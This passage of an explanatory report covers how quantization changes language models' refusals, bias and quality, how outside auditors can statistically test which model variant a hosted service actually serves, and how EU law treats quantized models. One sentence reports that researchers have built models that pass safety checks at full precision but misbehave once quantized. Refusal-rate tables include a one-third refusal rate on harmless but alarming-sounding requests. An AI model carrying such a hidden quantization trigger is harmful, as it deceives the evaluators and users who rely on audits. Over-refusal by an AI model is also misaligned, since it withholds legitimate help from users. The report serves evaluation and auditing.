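Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are hidden dangers, compared with none of the 22 GGUF builds at 4 bits or more. Rounding may not be the only reason, because Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in llama.cpp and the others in different software. A quality gain of over 8 points is also hard to explain by lost precision. If the programs format prompts differently, for example, that could both raise quality and lower refusal. Users would still get the less safe variant, but AWQ and GPTQ would not be the cause.

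Results also depend on how refusals are counted. The study counted them by searching for set phrases and by using a judge model, and the two counts differed by 65 points for one Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B. The categories assigned to the ten builds in the table seem more reliable than this gap suggests, because none changed when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them.

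Kadadekar also checked whether quality and safety rise and fall together within each model. BERTScore rose with refusal in three models and fell with it in the other three. All 36 combinations of a quality measure and a safety measure were similarly split between models. Chance would produce roughly this result if the measures were unrelated, since six coin tosses all land the same way only 3% of the time. The split is therefore weak evidence that the relationship reverses from model to model, but a dependable substitute for a safety test should have shown the same direction in all six.

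A more sensitive quality measure may not help much, since Kaya found that a build's refusals could change even when it predicted harmless text almost as well as the original.

### Screening builds by how they refuse

Kadadekar proposes a cheaper screen for deciding which builds need a full safety test. A model with stable safety training tends to open its refusals with the same few phrases, and builds that lost refusals also tended to lose this habit. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) combines four changes from the baseline: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the rate of distinct openings, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length of a refusal. Its score is

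$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the size of each change, scaled from 0 to 1 across all the builds. The weight $w_i$ is larger for features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the most common opening lost 33.5 points of its share and refusals grew by 68 tokens on average, which contributed to a score of 0.43. Kadadekar treats scores below 0.10 as low risk. This cutoff sent 22 of the 45 builds to direct safety testing, including all ten in the table.

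The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because Kadadekar used the same 45 builds to set the weights and cutoffs and to measure the result. A partial check left out one build at a time, recalculated the weights and scaling from the other 44, scored the missing build, and again caught all ten. But the four features and the cutoff stayed the same, and other builds of the same model remained in the data. Leaving out whole models would have been a harder test, since three of the ten builds come from Llama-3.2-1B. Even if the ten were independent, catching all of them would be compatible with a true detection rate of 72%.

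A developer could do equally well on these data with a much cruder rule, testing every AWQ and GPTQ build and every GGUF build below 4 bits without looking at any refusals. That rule sends 23 builds to testing and also catches all ten. Like RTSI, it comes from looking at the results first, and it might fail on the next model.

RTSI also saves less work than it seems to, because its features come from the model's refusals. The developer still has to send each build the harmful requests and collect the replies. RTSI mainly saves the work of judging those replies and running the other safety tests. Kadadekar recommends the screen only for finding builds that need more testing, not for declaring the rest safe, and says users should recalibrate it for models above 13 billion weights, other languages or conversations of several turns. Kadadekar looked for outside data to test it on, but found no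 public collection of raw refusals from several compressed versions of one model.

Internal measures weren't an adequate substitute for a new evaluation either. Kadadekar compared the direction associated with refusal in the original models and their AWQ and GPTQ builds. It stayed almost the same in every build (cosine similarity above 0.97), including those that had lost most of their refusals. Three other internal measures also failed to identify the dangerous builds. The internal measure in *Silent Alarm* takes little compute because it needs no generated answers. But the paper points out that a model can recognize a dangerous request internally and still comply, so a good result wouldn't establish that the build refuses such requests.

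### Harms that refusal tests don't cover

A refusal test at least measures safety directly. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that such tests miss other harms, and bases several policy proposals on this. Its data come from *QuantiBias*, Ferrara's July 2026 paper, which tested Qwen3.6-27B on standard safety tests and on 320 open-ended requests in eight languages. These requests leave room for a stereotype without necessarily requiring one. In one, a landlord wants a polite message for tenants who are behind on rent, some of them students and some middle-aged.

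These are the results with the model's reasoning switched off for the open-ended requests:

| Test | BF16 | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Refused harmless requests that sound alarming | 33.2% | 33.0% | 33.4% | 34.0% |
| Chose the unbiased answer (BBQ, multiple choice) | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Gave a stereotype, according to Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
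| Gave a stereotype, according to Qwen3-8B | not run | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

Scores on the standard tests hardly change, even at about one bit per weight, while Claude found stereotypes in roughly a quarter of the open-ended answers. However, Ferrara didn't run the open-ended test on the full-precision BF16 model, which may give stereotypes just as often. These figures are therefore not enough to support the article's warning that a compressed model can reach users "measurably more biased".

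The paper has some indirect evidence about the missing baseline. Ferrara also tested 8-bit and 2-bit builds from five other model families, and Claude found stereotypes in 20% to 30% of the answers in every family. The differences between the 8-bit and 2-bit builds were small enough to be due to chance. Since 8-bit builds usually behave much like their originals, the full-precision models probably give stereotypes at a similar rate. But with only 60 answers per build, a rate of 25% has a 95% interval of about ±11 points, so a substantial change could go undetected.

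Ferrara acknowledges that it is uncertain whether the rate rises with compression, and that the answer depends on the judge. Qwen3-8B's count nearly doubles between the 4-bit and 1-bit builds, while Claude's stays roughly flat. One reason to trust Claude's count more is that its verdicts matched those of another outside judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 85% of 160 answers, whereas Qwen3-8B's verdicts were uncorrelated with those of either.

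But even an outside judge can count harmless answers as biased. In one Spanish request, a user asked for a paragraph for a company party praising the dedication of colleagues, some of them from Bolivia and Ecuador. The 1-bit build wrote one, and the paper lists it among the genuine stereotypes. The request is one of 48 for which Qwen3-8B judged all six of the 4-bit build's answers neutral but at least one of the 1-bit build's biased. Some requests would fit this pattern even if the builds were equally biased. If every answer from either build had a 5% chance of being judged biased, about 62 of the 320 requests would fit it. A judge from outside the Qwen family also rated how harmful the 48 answers were, and found no biased content in ten.

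Another test in the same paper, in which the model continues an already biased text, gives better evidence of a rise. According to Claude, the share of biased continuations rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits. With about 960 answers per build, this is far more than chance would explain, but the paper again gives no full-precision rate. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that quantization slightly increases stereotypes and unfairness in generated text, especially under heavy compression, but can make a model less toxic.

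A refusal test therefore can't replace a test of open-ended answers, whether or not quantization makes those answers worse. A developer who has never tested open-ended answers for stereotypes doesn't know how often they appear at full precision either, and repeating the refusal test on each build won't measure that. The open-ended test should also use the reasoning setting that users get. As measured with Qwen3-8B, reasoning before answering roughly halved the rate of stereotypes in Qwen3.6-27B but made almost no difference in Gemma-4-31B.

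### Bias scores before and after quantization

In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, to five quantized builds of each on 13 English datasets. After correction for multiple tests, only 11.4% of the average bias scores changed significantly, about as often for the better as for the worse. An evaluator who looked only at averages would usually have seen no problem.

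Individual answers changed much more often. Even where the average score showed no significant change, 13–14% of answers changed on BBQ and on a word-association test, and 21% changed on a set of multi-turn conversations. The conversation figure depends on a judge model, Llama Guard 3. When Hua and colleagues checked this judge, only 40–55% of the changes it flagged on some datasets were real, so they treat the rates on those datasets as upper limits. The BBQ and word-association figures don't have this problem, because the software picked the fixed answer to which the model assigned the highest probability.

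The BBQ score was stable at 97% in *QuantiBias*, and the result differs from the other study's partly because the models answered the questions differently. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. Ferrara's model nearly always chose that answer. The models in the other study gave it almost no probability and were often split about evenly between two social groups, so a small rounding error could change their choice. One model passing BBQ is therefore weak evidence about another model, even on the same questions.

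Quantization can also reduce biased answers about one group while increasing them about another. In the quantized builds of Qwen2.5-14B, the share of biased answers fell by 10.3% on questions about short people and rose by 7% on questions about men. Averaged over all the models, the changes were −1.1% and +1.6%. The extremes for single builds were −14.1% for short people and +18.6% for men, though these came from different models. To reuse an old bias score, a developer would need to check that it still holds for each group, which takes many more prompts than checking an overall average.

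Quantization can change which model ranks best. On the multi-turn conversations, Qwen2.5-3B moved from fifth place to first after 4-bit rounding, and Llama-3.2-1B dropped from second to fourth. A company that picks the least biased model at 16 bits and then quantizes it may no longer have the least biased option. Larger models weren't consistently more stable.

As with exam questions and refusals, borderline answers were the most likely to change. Answers the original model was very uncertain about changed 10–20% of the time, compared with less than 2% on most datasets for answers it was confident about. An evaluator with a limited budget could therefore concentrate on topics where the original model is often uncertain. A retest is still necessary because the uncertainty doesn't predict whether the new answers will be more or less biased.

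### Results from other models and fields

Published results for similar models may also be a poor substitute for a new evaluation, because models of similar size can differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits, including on 450 harmful medical requests. At 16 bits, refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a gap of almost 65 points. The largest change from quantization was a drop of under 7 points, for Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits. Two of the five models had no instruction tuning, which explains part of the gap, but the other three still ranged from about 37% to 75%.

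A hospital's choice of model evidently matters more than its choice of precision, but quantizing the chosen model isn't necessarily harmless. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 30 fewer of the 450 requests, while its score on a medical licensing exam barely changed (from 59.6% to 58.9%). The refusal counts come from a keyword search, which is less reliable than labeling by careful readers.

Results can fail to transfer even between two 4-bit GPTQ builds of the same model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.3% on the licensing exam at 16 bits and 53.1% in a 4-bit build calibrated on Wikipedia text. A 4-bit build calibrated on medical exam questions, which match the task more closely, scored only 26.9%, near the 25% expected from guessing. Some of this drop may reflect a problem with answer format rather than lost knowledge, since even the 16-bit model scored below chance, at 17.8%, on another four-option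 exam.

English results may not carry over to other languages, since Al Hakim and colleagues found larger safety losses outside English. However, English scores changed more than French ones on a test that measures stereotypes more directly from the model's probabilities.

Results transfer best at 8 bits. In the clinical study, no 8-bit build lost more than 1.9% of its score on the multiple-choice exams. Hua and colleagues found significant changes in about 2% of average bias scores at 8 bits, compared with 9–13% for the 4-bit methods. In Kadadekar's data, the judge model's refusal rate changed by at most 2.6 points in the 8-bit builds. This evidence could reasonably justify a shorter test of an 8-bit build. Skipping the test is riskier, because a faulty conversion can damage a build at any precision, as may have happened to the 8-bit build of Llama-3.1-70B that did badly on instruction following.

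All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the model. Researchers have built models to pass checks at full precision and misbehave once quantized, so a clean result for the original is especially weak evidence about the quantized version when the weights come from an untrusted source.

For small models, skipping the safety test saves very little compute. Kadadekar's safety tests took about 35 GPU-hours to run and 15 to judge across all 51 rows, or roughly one GPU-hour per build. The quality tests meant to replace them took about 40 GPU-hours. Evaluations that need human experts or long agent tasks require far more resources, so developers have a stronger reason to reuse those results, but none of these studies tested whether the results hold for a quantized build.

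## Can a user tell which variant is being served?

Someone who downloads a model can inspect the file, but a customer of a hosted service sees only the replies and the version identifier, which usually don't reveal the precision of the weights. The statistical tests that outsiders can run detect many 4-bit builds but often miss 8-bit ones. When a test does find a difference, it could have many causes besides quantization.

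### What a version identifier fixes

Commercial developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually let customers request either a general name, which the company can point to newer releases, or a dated or numbered version. The choice can greatly affect performance. Panin (2026), in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control*, describes Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of GPT-4's March and June 2023 releases. Accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, because the newer release put extra formatting around its code.

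A dated version prevents that kind of switch, but an identifier such as "gpt-4-0613" contains only a product name and a date. It doesn't specify the number format, the precision of the KV cache, the serving software or the hardware, so a company could change any of these and keep the identifier. Panin cites a warning from La Malfa and colleagues that providers do alter the serving layer behind pinned identifiers. A customer who needs a fixed precision therefore needs the company to promise it explicitly.

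Several companies can serve the same release of an open model under the same name. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin looked at nine companies that sold access to Llama models in summer 2024. Only two disclosed optimizations that change a model's output. Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar requests, and Together AI mentioned quantization.

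OpenRouter now gives a precision label for many of the providers it lists, and customers can insist on a particular one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports labels that include fp4, fp8, fp16, bf16 and "unknown". Such a label narrows the possibilities but doesn't identify the build. For example, "fp4" could mean MXFP4 or NVFP4, and it doesn't show how the provider chose the rounding or whether the provider also rounds the activations and cache.

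### What a file name fixes

The names of the GGUF files that llama.cpp uses include labels such as Q3_K_M. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) explains that the label names a fixed mixture of formats for the model's different tensors. Many people instead read the digit as the number of bits.

A quantized file's label can be far from its actual precision. For the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model, which has half a billion weights, the files labelled q2_K and q3_K average 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight. The 2-bit and 3-bit formats store weights in blocks of 256, but the rows of this model's matrices are 896 weights long, or three and a half blocks, so the software falls back to 4-bit formats for most of the matrices.

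The mixture behind a label can also change between llama.cpp versions. When Patodiya rebuilt Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini with the mixture from an older Q2_K file, the build averaged 2.96 bits per weight and solved none of 164 programming problems. With the current Q2_K mixture, it averaged 3.16 bits per weight and solved 21. Anyone comparing "Q2_K" results from different years could mistake a change in the mixture for a difference between models.

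The file behind a name can also change. Unsloth replaced its Qwen3.8 builds five days after the model's release, and one of the files in Patodiya's study changed between two rounds of testing. Conversely, the same weights can appear under different names. The older Phi-3.5 file was available from four places, three of them under unrelated names. Two of the copies were byte-for-byte identical to it, and another had the same weights but a different file hash.

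### Broken files in a public registry

A correct label doesn't guarantee that the build works. In August 2026, Patodiya tested this on 305 builds from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. These were all the builds from 15 model lines that were instruction-tuned, could write code, had their format in their name and were at most 8 GB. Each build first attempted 15 easy Python problems. If it solved two or fewer and a high-precision build of the same model solved at least eight, it then attempted all 164 problems in a larger test.

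Seven of the 305 builds (2.3%) hardly worked. Six solved none of the 164 problems, and the seventh solved six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit builds of models with at most 4 billion weights, and they made up 14.6% of the 48 builds in that group. The real total may be higher, because the method can't detect a model that does badly at every precision.

These builds run without crashing and produce text at the normal speed, and some of it looks sensible at first. When asked for a one-line function that measures the length of a string, a 3-bit build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote a fluent introduction, the function's name and its documentation, but left out the code.

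To find the cause, Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights without calibration data (an importance matrix). All five matched Ollama's files in every tensor, so Ollama's files were what the standard procedure produces, and the procedure itself had failed on these models. An earlier version of the study had concluded that the conversions were defective after comparing the failing files with another publisher's working builds, but that publisher had used calibration data and Ollama had not.

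| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B build | Problems solved without calibration (of 164) | Problems solved with an importance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| q2_K | 0 | 106–113 |
| q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 |
| q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 |
| q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 |

The range for q3_K_S covers every calibrated build tested. The other three ranges cover only Patodiya's own builds, made with two different calibration texts. Another publisher's builds with an importance matrix scored similarly (104, 81 and 77). The importance matrix repaired the 2-bit build better than the 3-bit ones, for reasons Patodiya couldn't identify. The smaller 1.5-billion-weight model still worked after the same uncalibrated procedure, so a user can't predict the failures from the label and the method alone.

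Users can test a file fairly quickly before relying on it. The 15 problems took a median of 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and Patodiya found no complete failures among 66 builds that had passed. But the test covers only Python and would miss a moderate loss of quality or a loss of refusals. Ollama's pages gave users no warning, and the five rebuilt files were still online, unchanged, in October 2026.

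### Changed behaviour under a fixed name

Hosted models can also change for reasons unrelated to their stored weights. Anthropic has described two such cases in unusual detail.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes poor responses from Claude between August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often.

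By Panin's account, the routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*. On Google's cloud platform, which also offers Claude, it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. So customers who asked for the same model in the same week could get very different service depending on where they bought it.

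The last of the three faults was in the step that finds the most likely next tokens. A fast approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for some batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved some related operations to FP32. This raised the numerical precision of part of the calculation while customers went on using the same model names.

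Anthropic also said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). Customers can't check this directly. But the bugs are enough to explain the complaints, so the complaints aren't evidence of hidden quantization. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that outside commentators pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms.

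The other episode concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. After weeks of complaints, the company traced the problem in April 2026 to three changes in the software around the model:

| Date introduced | Change | Purpose | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Faster responses | By 20 April |
| 26 March | Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour, and through a bug on every later turn as well | Faster resumption | 10 April |
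| 16 April | Instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words | Less wordy output | 20 April |

LeadDev gives the dates the changes began and reports that Anthropic later called the first change a mistake. Anthropic wrote that the deletion bug made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The weights stayed the same throughout, and customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). An evaluator who tested Claude Opus 4.6 through the API in March would therefore have tested a different served variant from the one programmers were using in Claude Code. The first change could well have had a larger effect than careful quantization, since changing the reasoning effort affected Qwen3.8's science scores far more than going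 from 16 bits to 4 did.

Even Anthropic had trouble detecting the problem. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like evidence of a broad, inconsistent decline. The company says the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its internal use of the tool nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

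Panin reports that subscribers have brought a consolidated class action in a federal court in California, *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation*, alleging that Anthropic wrongfully degraded its paid Pro and Max subscriptions between 4 March and 6 May 2026. That period extends 16 days past the date by which Anthropic says it had fixed all three problems. Panin calls the changes intentional. Anthropic did choose to lower reasoning effort and shorten the text, with the stated aims of speed and brevity, but the repeated deletion was a bug. Panin runs a company that builds AI computing systems, so he has a commercial interest in persuading readers to leave hosted services.

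### Comparing two samples of text

An outsider can run an open model's published weights and compare the output with a hosted service's. Comparing one answer from each doesn't help, because a model that samples its words at random rarely writes the same thing twice. Gao and colleagues therefore collect many answers from each source and test whether both samples could have come from the same distribution.

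In their simulations, the auditor takes 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asks for continuations of up to 50 tokens. With ten continuations per passage, that makes 250 from the reference build and 250 from the service. To compare two continuations of the same passage, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token. This count is the string kernel $k$. The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines the average counts:

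$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}(\text{ref}, \text{ref}) + \bar{k}(\text{API}, \text{API}) - 2\,\bar{k}(\text{ref}, \text{API}).$$

It is large when continuations resemble others from the same source more than they resemble those from the other source.

Suppose the reference build continues a sentence with "the old bridge" and "the old tower", while the API gives "the new bridge" and "a new tower". The two reference continuations have the same word in two positions, and the two from the API in one. The four mixed pairs have 2, 0, 1 and 1 matches, an average of 1. The statistic is 2 + 1 − (2 × 1) = 1.

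A permutation test shows whether the observed statistic is unusually large. The auditor pools all the continuations, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. If the source makes no difference, the real split should look like any other. The four continuations in the example can be split into pairs in only two other ways. One gives 1 again and the other gives −2, so two of the three splits reach the observed value and the p-value is 2/3. Four continuations are clearly too few for this test.

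With 250 continuations from each source and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. The changes were 4-bit and 8-bit quantization, conversion to FP16, and a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern that makes a model's text traceable. Gao and colleagues obtained these figures by drawing extra samples from the reference build instead of permuting, and found the same trends with permutation. The test was much weaker at distinguishing FP16 from FP32, which is also a smaller difference.

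At these rates, finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one. If an auditor initially thinks the service is as likely as not to have changed the model, a test that finds a difference raises the probability of a change to about 94%. A test that finds none lowers it only to about 19%, because the test misses nearly a quarter of real changes.

### Eleven of 31 services

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one a model served by a particular company, in summer 2024. They used four Llama models and requested every answer at temperature 1. To be fair to the companies, they counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the FP32 and the FP16 weights, and they used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Most of the audits cost well under a dollar.

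Eleven endpoints differed: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks AI and Replicate. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the test would flag fewer than one endpoint by chance on average. Every tested endpoint from Azure, Together AI, Deepinfra and Anyscale passed.

Together AI was the company that had disclosed its use of quantization. It may not have quantized the tested models, or its quantized builds may have been too close to the originals for the test to detect a difference. Either way, passing doesn't show that a service uses unquantized weights. Percy Liang, a co-author of the paper, also co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says the team shared nothing with any provider before publication.

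Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as Llama-3 8B was from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But Perplexity had not necessarily swapped the model. In the examples shown, Perplexity's continuations were unusually alike, with three in a row giving the same publisher and year for a book. Sampling at a lower temperature than the auditors had requested could produce that pattern without any quantization.

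A difference in text is also weak evidence of a difference in quality. On programming problems, the statistical distance between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. The test checks whether two distributions are exactly equal, so with enough samples it would detect even a harmless change. A customer who cares about accuracy or refusals needs a test with an equivalence margin for that behaviour.

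### Quantized builds that tests miss

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies more heavily on the reference build, a local copy of the model. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, the test collects one response from the service and 100 from the local copy. It scores each response by how predictable its tokens are to the local copy. To compute the score, it takes the logarithm of each token's rank among the local copy's possible next tokens, then averages over the response.

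They then rank the service's response by score among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 63 of them, its percentile is 0.63. If the service runs the same model, every percentile is equally likely, so the percentiles from 100 prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A build that picks slightly less predictable words would produce too many values near 1. A standard test for uneven spread then gives the p-value.

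Zhu and colleagues compared this rank-based test with the string test on three small models. They varied the share of responses that came from the quantized build from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. Since the false-alarm rate was 5%, a useless test would score about 0.05:

| Quantized build | Rank-based test | String test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
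| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Neither test reliably detected the 8-bit builds of Mistral and Gemma. If a service passes the rank-based test for one of these models, the customer learns almost nothing about whether it uses 8-bit weights.

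The builds that are hardest to detect usually also behave most like their originals, which makes the difficulty of detecting them less worrying. But tests on ordinary prompts could easily miss a change that only affects responses to harmful requests, since these make up little of normal use. A customer worried about refusals would do better to send harmful prompts and count the refusals than to rely on a general test of the output text.

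Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several simpler methods and found most inadequate for detecting quantization. They trained classifiers to tell four original models from their FP8 and INT8 builds, using 10,000 responses from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. The paper cites earlier work in which similar classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time.

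Asking the model doesn't work either. Models could often name their family and developer, but they gave reliable answers about technical details such as their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A model can't observe how a server stores its weights, so it can only guess or repeat something from its training data or instructions.

Benchmarks were only slightly better at telling the variants apart. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU at full precision and 77.84% in FP8, and on GPQA Diamond the FP8 build scored higher. The loss was clearer for the 8B model, which fell from 65.4% to 61.6% on GSM8K. But its full-precision score had a standard deviation of 4.7 points between runs, so an outsider who ran the benchmark only once would learn little from a 3.8-point gap.

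Cai and colleagues also switched off random sampling and compared the outputs of hosted copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with those of local copies. Across 100 prompts, no output matched exactly. Different hardware and serving software can cause this even when the weights are identical, so requiring a word-for-word match would fail nearly every honest provider.

Token probabilities give a stronger signal than text because they can shift even when the chosen word stays the same. However, the team also found small differences in these probabilities between two serving programs and between two types of GPU. More importantly, many services don't provide them. In the team's March 2025 survey of 11 services, four, including Anthropic and AWS Bedrock, returned no token probabilities, and others returned only the chosen token's probability. The method also needs the original weights, so it can't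 be used on closed models.

### Asking for random numbers

Zhang and colleagues developed a different test, IRIS, that needs only the returned text. It prompts a model for random digits or coin tosses. Language models are bad at producing random sequences, and each deviates from randomness in its own way, such as by favouring certain digits or alternating too often. IRIS turns each reply into 179 measurements of such patterns and trains a classifier on them. Because the prompts have no right answer, every reply carries some information about how the model picks its tokens.

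IRIS is mainly meant to detect when a service replaces one model with another, and to estimate in advance how many queries an audit needs. Its comparison of real providers is the part most relevant to quantization. Zhang and colleagues chose three open models on OpenRouter, fixed the provider for each request, and collected 1,906 responses. For every pair of providers, they measured how well a classifier could tell the two apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

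They could distinguish 14 of the 15 pairs. A selection shows how these results relate to the precision labels:

| Model | Provider and label | Provider and label | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Novita, bf16 | WandB, fp16 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepInfra, fp8 | Together, fp8 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepInfra, fp8 | Novita, bf16 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepInfra, fp4 | Novita, fp8 | 0.97 |
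| Mistral Nemo | DeepInfra, fp8 | Novita, fp8 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | DeepInfra, fp8 | DekaLLM, fp8 | 1.00 |

The only pair that looked alike was the two 16-bit services, which fits their labels, as does the gap between 4-bit and 8-bit DeepSeek. But two Llama services that were both labeled fp8 were about as easy to tell apart as an fp8 and a bf16 service. For Mistral Nemo, one provider that reported fp8 could be told apart perfectly from two others that reported the same precision. Matching labels are evidently not enough to establish that two services are serving the same variant.

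Zhang and colleagues attribute the fp8 differences to kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the calculations on a GPU. This is plausible for the smaller gaps, but a perfect separation seems large for rounding differences alone, and a different prompt template or default setting could also explain it. The test can't show which explanation is right. It also measures random digits, which few customers ask for, so it doesn't show which provider's answers are better.

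### Why a mismatch doesn't prove quantization

Small differences in text handling can make a model look like a different one. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's hosted service, the string test found a difference in every trial, while the rank-based test found one in only 18.8%. The string test found so many because the service left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position, so otherwise identical texts no longer matched. After the team restored the space, the string test found a difference in 21.1% of trials.

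A missing chat template can do much more damage. A chat model expects its input in a particular layout, called a template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Patodiya found two community files of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, with 3-bit and 4-bit weights, that lacked this template, so the software used a generic one. The models tended to invent further turns and solved only 16 and 18 of the 164 programming problems. With the right template, the same files solved 98 and 101. A customer who saw the first pair of scores might well have blamed the quantization.

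Hardware alone has a smaller effect. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same weights on two types of GPU, the string test reported a difference in 8.4% to 14.2% of trials, somewhat more than the expected 5%. It reported a difference in over 94% of trials for Llama-3.2-3B at two commercial providers, Nebius and Novita. Those services probably differ from the reference in something other than the GPU, but the result doesn't show what. Batching and reused caches can also change a model's output, so an auditor should measure the variation between identical runs before interpreting a mismatch.

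Other possible causes include extra instructions added by the provider, a watermark, further training, or a different model altogether. Some resellers do serve a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that about 45.8% of the endpoints failed a model identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model from a Chinese developer.

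An auditor who suspects quantization can test for it by making or downloading likely quantized builds, running them locally with the same template and settings, and comparing the service with each. If the service differs from the 16-bit reference but matches an FP8 build, quantization becomes a much better explanation. Patodiya's rebuilds worked similarly and overturned the study's first diagnosis. But a match with one FP8 build doesn't rule out another that behaves much the same.

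The model's developer is better placed to run such comparisons because it knows the intended template, settings and precision. Patodiya's list of earlier audits includes the Kimi Vendor Verifier, described there as testing other companies' deployments of Moonshot AI's Kimi models. For Kimi K3, the appropriate reference would be Moonshot's own MXFP4 release. A provider that served those weights faithfully should pass, even though it would be running a 4-bit build.

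### Closed models

Customers of closed models such as Claude or GPT can't run a reference build, but they can compare two platforms that offer the same model, or compare a service's current responses with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues note that their test also works with earlier responses as the reference. It can then show that the service has changed since a given date, but not whether the first sample came from the variant that the developer evaluated.

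Panin recommends that businesses keep a set of ten prompts for each important task and rerun them every month. This takes little effort and would catch a collapse in quality, but ten prompts are too few to detect subtler changes reliably. If a new variant changes 5% of answers, there is only a 40% chance that the set includes any of them. Some answers also differ between runs at ordinary sampling temperatures, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of a new variant.

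Faults that affect only a fraction of the traffic are even harder to find. An audit of 250 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 would have included about two misrouted requests at the early rate of 0.8%, and about 40 in the worst hour of the incident, when the rate peaked at 16%. A customer who ran the audit on another day, or through Google's platform, could have found nothing wrong.

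## Do laws and company safety policies treat a quantized variant as the same model?

Under EU rules, a developer's quantized version of its own model is legally the same model, although the developer may still have to reassess its risks. A company that quantizes another developer's model takes on almost no duties for the result. California's main law on advanced models requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version but doesn't define the term. The largest AI companies' own policies have mostly called for new tests when a model becomes more capable, and quantization seldom makes a model more capable. Customers often can't detect a change in precision themselves, so whether anyone has to test the new variant depends largely on these rules.

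### How the EU draws the line

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name. Providers must document their models. If a model presents "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations.

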